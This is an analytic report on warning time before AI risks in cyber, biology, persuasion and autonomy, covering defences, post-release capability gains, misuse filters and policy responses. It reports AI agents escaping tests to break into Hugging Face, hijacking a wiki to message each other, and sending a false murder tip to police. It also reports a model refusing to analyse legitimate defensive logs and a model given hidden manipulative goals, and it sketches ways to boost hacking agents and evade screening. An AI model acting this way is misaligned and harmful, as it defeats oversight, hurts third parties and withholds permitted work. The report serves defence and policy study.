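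Screening can adapt more quickly because it is partly a software problem. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of dangerous sequences. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the screening programs no longer detected them reliably. They worked with the makers of those programs on updates that greatly improved detection, without waiting for an attack. Screening is limited, however, because a customer can look for a supplier that does not do it.

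Toner argues that the buffer for one ability has already opened, citing OpenAI's report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI finished no more often than those without it, which suggests that there was more time than this implied. Extra time would help in building a stockpile, which can take years.

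### Labels, identity checks and cut-offs

It is less clear what defence would work against persuasion. Bernardi and colleagues list several possible defences for elections, including checks that social media users are human, public awareness campaigns, records of where a video came from and, in extreme cases, a second vote. They offer these as illustrations, without claiming that any of them works.

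Experiments suggest that labels do not make AI-written messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. Readers may reasonably care more about whether an argument is good than about who wrote it.

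Advance warning has done somewhat better. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos explaining common tricks such as false dilemmas and scapegoating. Viewers became about 5% better at recognising the tricks when the videos ran as YouTube advertisements. This effect is small, and it is on recognition rather than belief. An AI that tailors a plausible argument to one reader might not need any of these tricks.

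Defenders can limit the spread of autonomous agents by making it harder for them to get and keep computers. In the earlier model of replication, R is the number of copies that one copy makes before somebody shuts it down. It equals the rate of copying multiplied by how long a copy survives. An agent that copies itself every ten days and survives for 11 has an R of 1.1 and can spread without limit. If cloud companies found and removed copies after eight days, R would be 0.8, and one escape would lead to five copies on average. If the agent then learned to copy itself twice as fast, R would rise to 1.6, and the companies would have to find copies within five days to stop the growth.

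Identity checks slow the first step, when an agent tries to rent computers or open an account. They are weaker against stolen access codes like those the French-speaking activist used.

Governments can also cut off access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly identify its users' nationalities, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The order shows that access can be cut off within days when one company controls the model. But legitimate users also lost access, at a time when defenders most needed it. An order like this could not recall an open-weight model or an agent running on stolen machines.

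Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for buffers. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of facing machines more capable than themselves.

### Preparing before an incident

People tend to pay for defences after something has gone wrong. If adaptation works this way, a domain whose failures stay hidden gives little warning and also has the weakest defences when the threshold arrives. In the race model, defenders who start at once and double their protection every 12 months have 31 months before the threshold arrives. If they wait for an incident that comes in month 10, they have about 24 months, and if no incident comes, they have 19.

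Bernardi and colleagues answer that adaptation can be proactive as well as reactive. In Glasswing, for example, Anthropic and its partners began repairing software flaws because of what a model could do in tests, without waiting for criminals to show the same skill. But cyber was the easiest domain in which to try this, because software companies already had teams and routines for repairing flaws, and the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 had given them reason to worry about AI. The update to DNA screening is better evidence that adaptation can be proactive, since a laboratory demonstration prompted it in a domain with no publicly known AI-assisted attack. However, the update was cheap, and nobody has yet stockpiled equipment in response to a similar demonstration.

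Another advantage in biology is that many defences are also worth having against natural epidemics, so a government can justify disease monitoring without believing any forecast about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a broader case for such measures, arguing that restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint while resilience spreads defences across society. But thousands of organisations must then act, and the slowest remain easy targets.

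Where there are no incidents to learn from, people could measure the defences directly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes doing this in two steps. The first is to define the outcome wanted, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and the capacities thought to produce it. The second is to design a way to measure them. Before any attack, a hospital network could find out how many days it can run without its computers. The method is harder to apply to persuasion, because a government preparing early would first have to find a defence that works.

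Even early preparation can fail if the buffer is too short. Toner worries about several new threats arriving within a few years of each other, and about new techniques that suddenly make already released models much better at hacking.

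## Capability gained after a model is released

Toner's fear about already released models is plausible because a model can become more dangerous without its developer training a new one. Users can connect it to better software, let it work for longer, write better prompts or train it a little further. The capability added by these changes, or post-release gain, can push a model past a closing threshold between launches, when nobody is testing for it.

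### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known techniques for improving a trained model into five types. Tools let a model search the web or use a calculator. Prompting changes the wording of a request, for example by adding a solved problem. Scaffolding is software that divides a job into parts, keeps notes and passes work between copies of the model. Solution choice means producing many answers and picking one. Better data allows a short round of extra training on well-chosen examples.

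Each technique helps with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′, then:

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one case, a model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and submitted the one that a trained checker rated highest. It beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the compute used in the model's original training.

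Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which many more groups could afford.

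These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments, which may have used tests that overstated a technique's benefit. A figure can also be high because extra training compute hardly helps with a task, which makes any improvement look large by comparison. Gains also don't simply multiply when someone combines techniques, because returns probably diminish.

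A later estimate covers only the effect of running a model for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to perform as well, and one trained with a hundredth would need about 630 times as much. Performance eventually levels off as a model runs for longer, so an attacker with an old model cannot match every new one just by waiting.

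### What a small budget adds to hacking

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing, or eight hours on one advanced chip. They built the agent on an open-weight model and tested it on puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Without outside help, the agent could make more attempts, take more steps in each, revise its own instructions after failing, train on its own successes or redesign the software around it.

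The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best method raised the score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Part of that gain came from making several attempts, which a real target may not allow. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from those that keep track of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks after repeated failures.

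The number of attempts an attacker gets matters a great deal for weaker models. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is the 10% that UK AISI and CAISI observed, the model would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A simulation allows that many, but staff at a company that monitors its network closely might shut the attacker out after the first.

By 2026, longer runs were helping models solve harder problems. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with Irregular, many earlier models soon got stuck, so a larger token budget mostly increased the cost. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 a run. Each doubling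 of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI points out that a model scoring 5% at 2 million tokens might score 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold.

A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a small token budget can therefore miss a model's ability to carry out the long operations that a serious attack requires.

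Developers can also keep training a model under the same name. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A rule that required new tests only when a company announced a new model would not have covered this checkpoint.

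### Fine-tuning for biology and for hacking

The best side-by-side comparison of two domains comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars. OpenAI trained the model further to remove its refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

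| | Biology | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions, faulty laboratory procedures and web browsing | 264 hacking puzzles, with a terminal and web browsing |
| Change in scores | Large on several tests | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| What remained too hard | Finding errors in procedures as well as experts do | Every simulated network, unless the model had hints |
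| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Below it on most of OpenAI's tests, level on outside ones | Below it on every test |

Biology gained more than hacking here, which seems to contradict the Princeton result, but much of the biology gain came from removing the model's refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. Removing refusals makes the model's existing knowledge available to an attacker but doesn't add to it. Much of the rest of the gain came from browsing. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress on only 4% of them.

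The starting points also differed, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent. That left less to gain than with Princeton's simpler agent and easier puzzles. gpt-oss's remaining failures in hacking were mostly general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

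OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged both versions below its High level. That was reasonable evidence about one model and the methods of the time, but it is weak evidence about current open-weight models, which are much better agents.

### Agents on long tasks

Scaffolding matters most for autonomous operation, because an agent has to remember what it has done and recover from mistakes. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example in which a program let GPT-3.5 plan, test and revise its work. With this program, GPT-3.5 beat the more advanced GPT-4 on a coding test, though GPT-4 had only a few examples to work from. The gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold, but each answer took about 80 times as much computing to produce.

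Current agents can also summarise their earlier work when their memory fills up and carry on. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models this ability, along with larger compute budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer. The table shows the average gain beyond the largest budget testers normally allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in percentage points |
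|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

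The gains in the two software tests were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. The medical result is more striking, since increasing the budget 625-fold produced almost no gain. The maths figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

These tests cover the computer work an escaped agent would need to do, but not its dealings with people. An agent can easily check whether a program it installed is running, but it would have a much harder time telling whether the computer's owner has become suspicious, and a wrong guess could end the attempt.

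### Why checking matters

Of the four areas, cyber offence is the one where a released model is easiest to improve with few resources. An exploit either works or fails, and Wei and colleagues point out that one success can earn an attacker enough to pay for many failures. In Princeton's experiment, further training on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent's performance on new puzzles.

Feedback also helps with knowledge questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. This feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because models can already test much of that work by running code.

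In biology, a model can check its calculations, but someone has to do the experiment. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of their biology model vote on answers, but the extra computing did not improve its scores. An automated laboratory could run experiments and return the results directly to the model. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues already cited an AI agent connected to robotic equipment for making chemicals.

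Further training can make models more persuasive too, but testing whether it has worked requires human subjects. Capabilities are therefore likely to grow fastest after release in cyber offence and in the computing side of autonomous operation. In biology, there may still be one large jump when somebody removes an open model's refusals, followed by slower progress limited by laboratory work.

### The effect on warning time

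A capability gain after the opening event, such as the first visible misuse, brings the closing threshold nearer and shortens the warning interval. An earlier gain may also bring the opening event forward, so the interval may not change much.

In the earlier race between attack and defence, AI was four doublings short of the threshold and closed the gap in 19 months if defenders did nothing. If that forecast came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens, but attackers used 50 million, AI would reach the threshold in about six months. In AISI's tests, the higher limit lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, equivalent to 13 months of progress. Falling prices have a similar effect because they let criminals afford longer runs.

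A developer can block a new technique on models it runs itself, but if the weights are open, the technique works on every downloaded copy, including copies of models that passed safety tests. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who warns that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means requiring safeguards at a lower level of capability than the level of concern. AISI's results suggest that the buffer must be large. A developer that tests with 2.5 million tokens and wants safeguards ready before attackers can complete 16-hour tasks would have to act when the measured horizon reached about 2.3 hours. This figure accounts only for the gain from longer runs. The drawback of a buffer is that it would restrict some useful models unnecessarily.

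### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same techniques, and in some ways are better placed to do so. A company can copy its own network and attack the copy as often as it likes, while an intruder on the live network risks detection with each attempt. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every model found weaknesses worth fixing, and AISI expects models to find more with larger budgets.

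But defenders cannot install updates or manufacture vaccine doses just by using more computing time. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders must cover every route, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The gap between attack and defence stays the same if both sides gain equally and at the same time, but it narrows if attackers gain first. Suppose a new technique is worth three doublings to attackers when the gap is four doublings. The one that remains lasts 4.7 months at AISI's February pace. Defenders who get the same benefit within three months restore most of the gap, but by six months it has already closed.

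## Whether a warning in one domain brings safeguards in another

Defenders can also gain time from trouble in a domain that is not their own. Carry-over occurs when a warning about one risk leads people to build safeguards against another. In the invented timeline used earlier, biology's own warning lasts only from month 14 to month 16, but cyber misuse has been visible since month 0. Let L be the number of months before the cyber warning makes people start work on biological defences. The time it gives them is:

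Warning through carry-over = T(biology) − O(cyber) − L

If L is six months, they have ten months to prepare instead of two. Carry-over gives more time than biology's own warning whenever L is below 14 months.

Carry-over of technique means reusing a safeguard built for one risk against another. Carry-over of institution means that a law or agency created for one risk also covers others. Carry-over of belief means that people change their minds about AI in general after something goes wrong in one domain. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company can reuse a filter even if nobody's opinion has changed, and the public can become alarmed without any law passing.

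### Misuse filters, from biology to hacking

The best example of a reused technique is the misuse filter, a separate AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers published tests of filters trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical weapons. Against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model and slightly increased refusals of ordinary requests. In May 2025, Anthropic put such filters on Claude Opus 4, aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was.

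OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked those for dangerous content. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, the model's safety report described much the same two-stage system for hacking. In the same month, Anthropic added its cyber probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had recently used probes to make its weapons filters cheaper to run.

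The technique therefore took about nine months to spread from biology to cyber. Much of that delay probably reflects when models became good enough at hacking to need filters, rather than how long the engineering took. Test results and expert judgement prompted the biology filters, and neither company was responding to a biological attack. This case therefore shows that a safeguard can spread quickly, but not that an incident in one domain will lead to safeguards in another.

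Filters also work less well in cyber, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried Claude models, but they refused to analyse logs full of attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Suppose users send 1,000 legitimate requests a day about dangerous pathogens and 100,000 about software security. Filters that wrongly block 2% of these would block 20 requests a day in biology and 2,000 in security.

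Filters that block hacking by criminals can also help against misaligned agents, because an attack looks much the same whether a criminal or the agent chose the target. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the intrusions its agents carried out in tests run without those safeguards. Hacking filters would help less against agents that can cause harm without hacking, such as the one that sent a false murder tip to the police.

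### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had identified its own models as the intruders, so it was not written in response to the disclosure. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also cites an earlier cyber case, the Commerce Department's June order on two Anthropic models. Lieu objects that the department had to improvise with an export law that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

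The bill would make large developers keep the ability to shut down their models. Under the July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), they would also have 15 days to report any of these incidents:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
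- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

None of these incidents counts if it happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill does cover it, because the draft defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But most of the known intrusions from 2026 began in tests, so leaving their status in doubt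 is a serious weakness in a reporting rule.

Under the bill, a warning about hacking would bring safeguards for autonomous operation, since three of the bill's four triggers concern AI systems that escape control. It does less for biology. If someone tricked a model into helping with a pathogen and ten people died, the developer would probably have to report it, but a failed attempt that hurt nobody would usually go unreported. Failed attempts are the warnings that biology most lacks. The draft does tell the department to consider chemical and biological capabilities, along with cyber, when it updates the rules on which companies the law covers.

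Other bills have made little progress. In September the Senate blocked a Republican bill requiring a shutdown mechanism, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). A bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write standards for tracking agents and identifying who built them. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would prefer mandatory monitoring. He thinks the argument over kill switches is misplaced because agents cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, which matches what METR found early in the year. Monitoring would also have helped more than a kill switch in July, when OpenAI could stop its agents but took too long to see why it should. Still, a legal power to order a shutdown takes time to set up, so it would be a mistake to wait until agents can resist one.

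A federal law could also remove safeguards. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state alarmed by a biological incident would then have less power to respond. In November, one of the sponsors proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, but had not published a new text.

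### Inquiries and changes to testing

The European Union already had a law that applies across domains, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August. Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, which matter as much for biology as for hacking. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) describes one enforcement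 team that handles both unlabelled deepfakes and serious cyber risks, so the staff who learn from a break-in also work on a persuasion problem.

The EU may lack authority over tests because the Act exempts research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though lawyers have questioned this. The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog". OpenAI has since filed an incident report about a German wiki that its agents took over to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

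The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC's power does not depend on the kind of harm, so a false promise about biological safeguards could also break the law. But it applies to what companies tell consumers and how they treat them, so an honest company with weak safeguards might face little risk of enforcement.

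The developers changed their tests faster than any government changed a rule. Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began searching its records, and promised to monitor test runs continuously and check outside contractors more closely. OpenAI tightened its test environment, which slowed its own research somewhat. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, so the warning carried over from one firm to another within the same domain. The search covered only hacking tests and did not look for biological misuse that the company's filters had missed.

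| Response | Possible reach beyond hacking | Status in early December 2026 | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Strong for autonomy, weak for biology | In a House committee in late November; lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January | Broadband Breakfast |
| European Commission inquiry | All four domains | Assessing the companies' replies; formal investigations could open in December or January | Stanciuc |
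| FTC inquiry | Misleading claims about safety in any domain | Open; the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in late October | Axios |
| New controls on tests | Any test of an agent with access to computers | Announced by both companies in July | Anthropic; *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* |

### Why a disaster might not change minds

Laws and budgets depend on what people believe about AI, and a disaster may change those beliefs less than expected. Some researchers who want to halt work on more capable AI list eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event must be likely, come early enough for a response, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must blame AI for it, whether or not AI was responsible, and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. The researchers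 considered several possible events and found weaknesses in each.

| Event | In its favour as a warning | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI help | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; may overwhelm governments; AI would help with the response |
| Military use of AI | Armed robots facing civilians would shock people | Secrecy and gradual adoption; armed forces would want more AI |
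| AI attack on critical infrastructure | Likely, disruptive and fairly easy to trace to AI | Long predicted; people get used to attacks and ask for AI defences |

The main difficulty with a pandemic is working out where it came from and whether AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's involvement. An AI developer could search its records, but it may keep only conversations that its filters have flagged, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. The attacker could also split the work among several accounts.

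Military AI has the opposite problem, because its usefulness is obvious to the people in charge. The US military's Maven system, which helps identify targets, dates from 2017 and has spread gradually to tens of thousands of users. In Ukraine, ground robots do dangerous jobs that soldiers would otherwise do, which gives the public a reason to want more of them. If police used armed robots against a crowd, people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the developers of advanced AI.

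Cyberattacks can alarm the public. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to fuel shortages and panic buying although it did no physical damage. But the natural response to AI attacks is better AI defence, as Anthropic argued when it disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign. If a hostile state were behind an attack, much of the anger would be directed at that state.

These conditions are hard to meet together. If each of the first seven had an independent 80% chance of being met, an event would meet them all only 21% of the time. With four such events, the chance that at least one met them all would be 61%, although people may react less to each new event. The researchers also count it against an event if it leads people to build defences instead of restricting AI. That is too strict for warning intervals, because a pandemic that led governments to stockpile masks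 would raise the biology threshold even if nobody blamed AI.

COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that a warning in one domain would lead governments to adopt strong safeguards in another. It killed many millions of people, yet few countries have since invested heavily in cleaner indoor air or large stockpiles of protective equipment. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines to further talks. If a disaster on that scale brought only partial safeguards in its own domain, a smaller one in cyber is unlikely to bring strong safeguards in biology.

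The incidents of 2026 killed nobody but still attracted wide attention. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after them in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. These fears go well beyond hacking, which is consistent with a warning in one domain raising concern about others. But without answers to the same questions from before the summer, the poll cannot show how much the incidents changed people's minds.

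Alarms that turn out to be false may also make the public slower to believe the next real one. Giella reports that failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and CNN in November added to worries about AI and cyberattacks, although the director of national intelligence said an investigation had found no cyberattack.

### Shared developers and separate defenders

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An organised community of scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to press for better policy, but no equally strong group did this for hurricanes. The Kill Switch Act fits Birkland's account, since its sponsors already had a draft when the Hugging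 Face story broke. For a cyber incident to bring safeguards in biology, biosecurity experts would similarly need to have proposals ready when the incident got lawmakers' attention.

Safeguards carry over between domains most easily when they act on the AI model. A few companies make the leading models for every domain, and one weakness in a model can matter in several domains. If a trick that gets a model to write attack code also gets it to explain how to grow a pathogen, one repair may fix both. Filters, limits on access, incident reports and shutdown powers can also serve several domains. An agent's readiness to break rules is another source of risk that domains share, and training that reduced it would help wherever companies use agents.

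Safeguards that protect the target rarely carry over to another domain. Repairing software doesn't help a hospital that is short of masks. Project Glasswing improved software, and none of the legal responses to the 2026 incidents adds a vaccine or a check on DNA orders. Different people also do the work. In the United States, an agency within the Department of Homeland Security warns companies about computer break-ins, while the health department monitors disease, and experts in one field may have little to offer the other.

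A warning from another domain also helps less when the safeguard takes a long time to build. In the invented timeline, suppose the cyber warning gets biological defenders to start work in month 6. A filter that takes three months to adapt would be ready in month 9, before the threshold in month 16. A stockpile that takes a year would be ready in month 18, two months too late. The warning therefore helps most with models that developers still control, and least with open-weight models, where defenders have to rely on protecting the target, for example with stockpiles.

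A warning in one domain can even weaken defences in another. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government reorganised emergency management around terrorism. Birkland argued in 2009 that this had significantly reduced the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. If a government responded to a warning about hacking by cutting disease monitoring to pay for new cyber defences, it would make the same mistake, and the biology threshold would come sooner.

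## Persuasion and its effect on society's response

After a warning, people argue about what happened, who was to blame and what to do next. Persuasive AI could influence that argument whatever the warning was about. It could lead people to dismiss a disease outbreak, a break-in or an escaped agent. Persuasion might therefore shorten the time for useful action in the other three domains even if it never did uncontainable harm by itself. The argument for this has four premises:

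1. AI can shift opinion on a large scale.
2. Somebody, or an AI with aims of its own, would use this ability on AI policy or on a warning event.
3. The shift in opinion would delay action.
4. The delay would be longer than the time another domain has to spare.

The time to spare depends on the safeguard:

Spare time = T − O − L − B

The first three terms (the threshold date, the warning date and the months before work starts) come from the carry-over formula. B is the number of months the safeguard takes to build. In the invented timeline, the misuse filter was ready seven months before the biology threshold. If a campaign delayed the work by five months, the filter would still be ready in time, but a nine-month delay would make it two months late. The stockpile was already going to be late, so any delay would make it later.

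### How far a conversation can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 issues from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for an assigned position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation.

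Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial training stage, were 3.5 points apart. Based on the trend for size alone, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute.

Outsiders can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, then sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

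The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. The number of claims a model made mattered most.

Later models are more persuasive than professional persuaders, at least in writing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found early Claude models about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a follow-up with 19,145 people, found newer models more persuasive than the advertisements. On one immigration policy, a conversation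 with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The follow-up could not fully confirm the finding about facts, since the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare, but AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

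Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported experiments in *Nature* in which a chatbot argued for one candidate in a national election. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The US sample was about 2,300 people. In Canada and Poland, where the samples totalled about 3,600 people, opponents shifted by about 10 points. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

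Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with questions about public policy, investments and health supplements. They told the model to use manipulative tactics on one group. For a second group, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

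On policy questions, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies to the first group and 8.8% of its replies to the second. Both groups changed their minds more than the card readers did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where it sometimes did worse than the cards. A test on investment advice is therefore poor evidence of how well the same model could persuade people not to worry about a pathogen.

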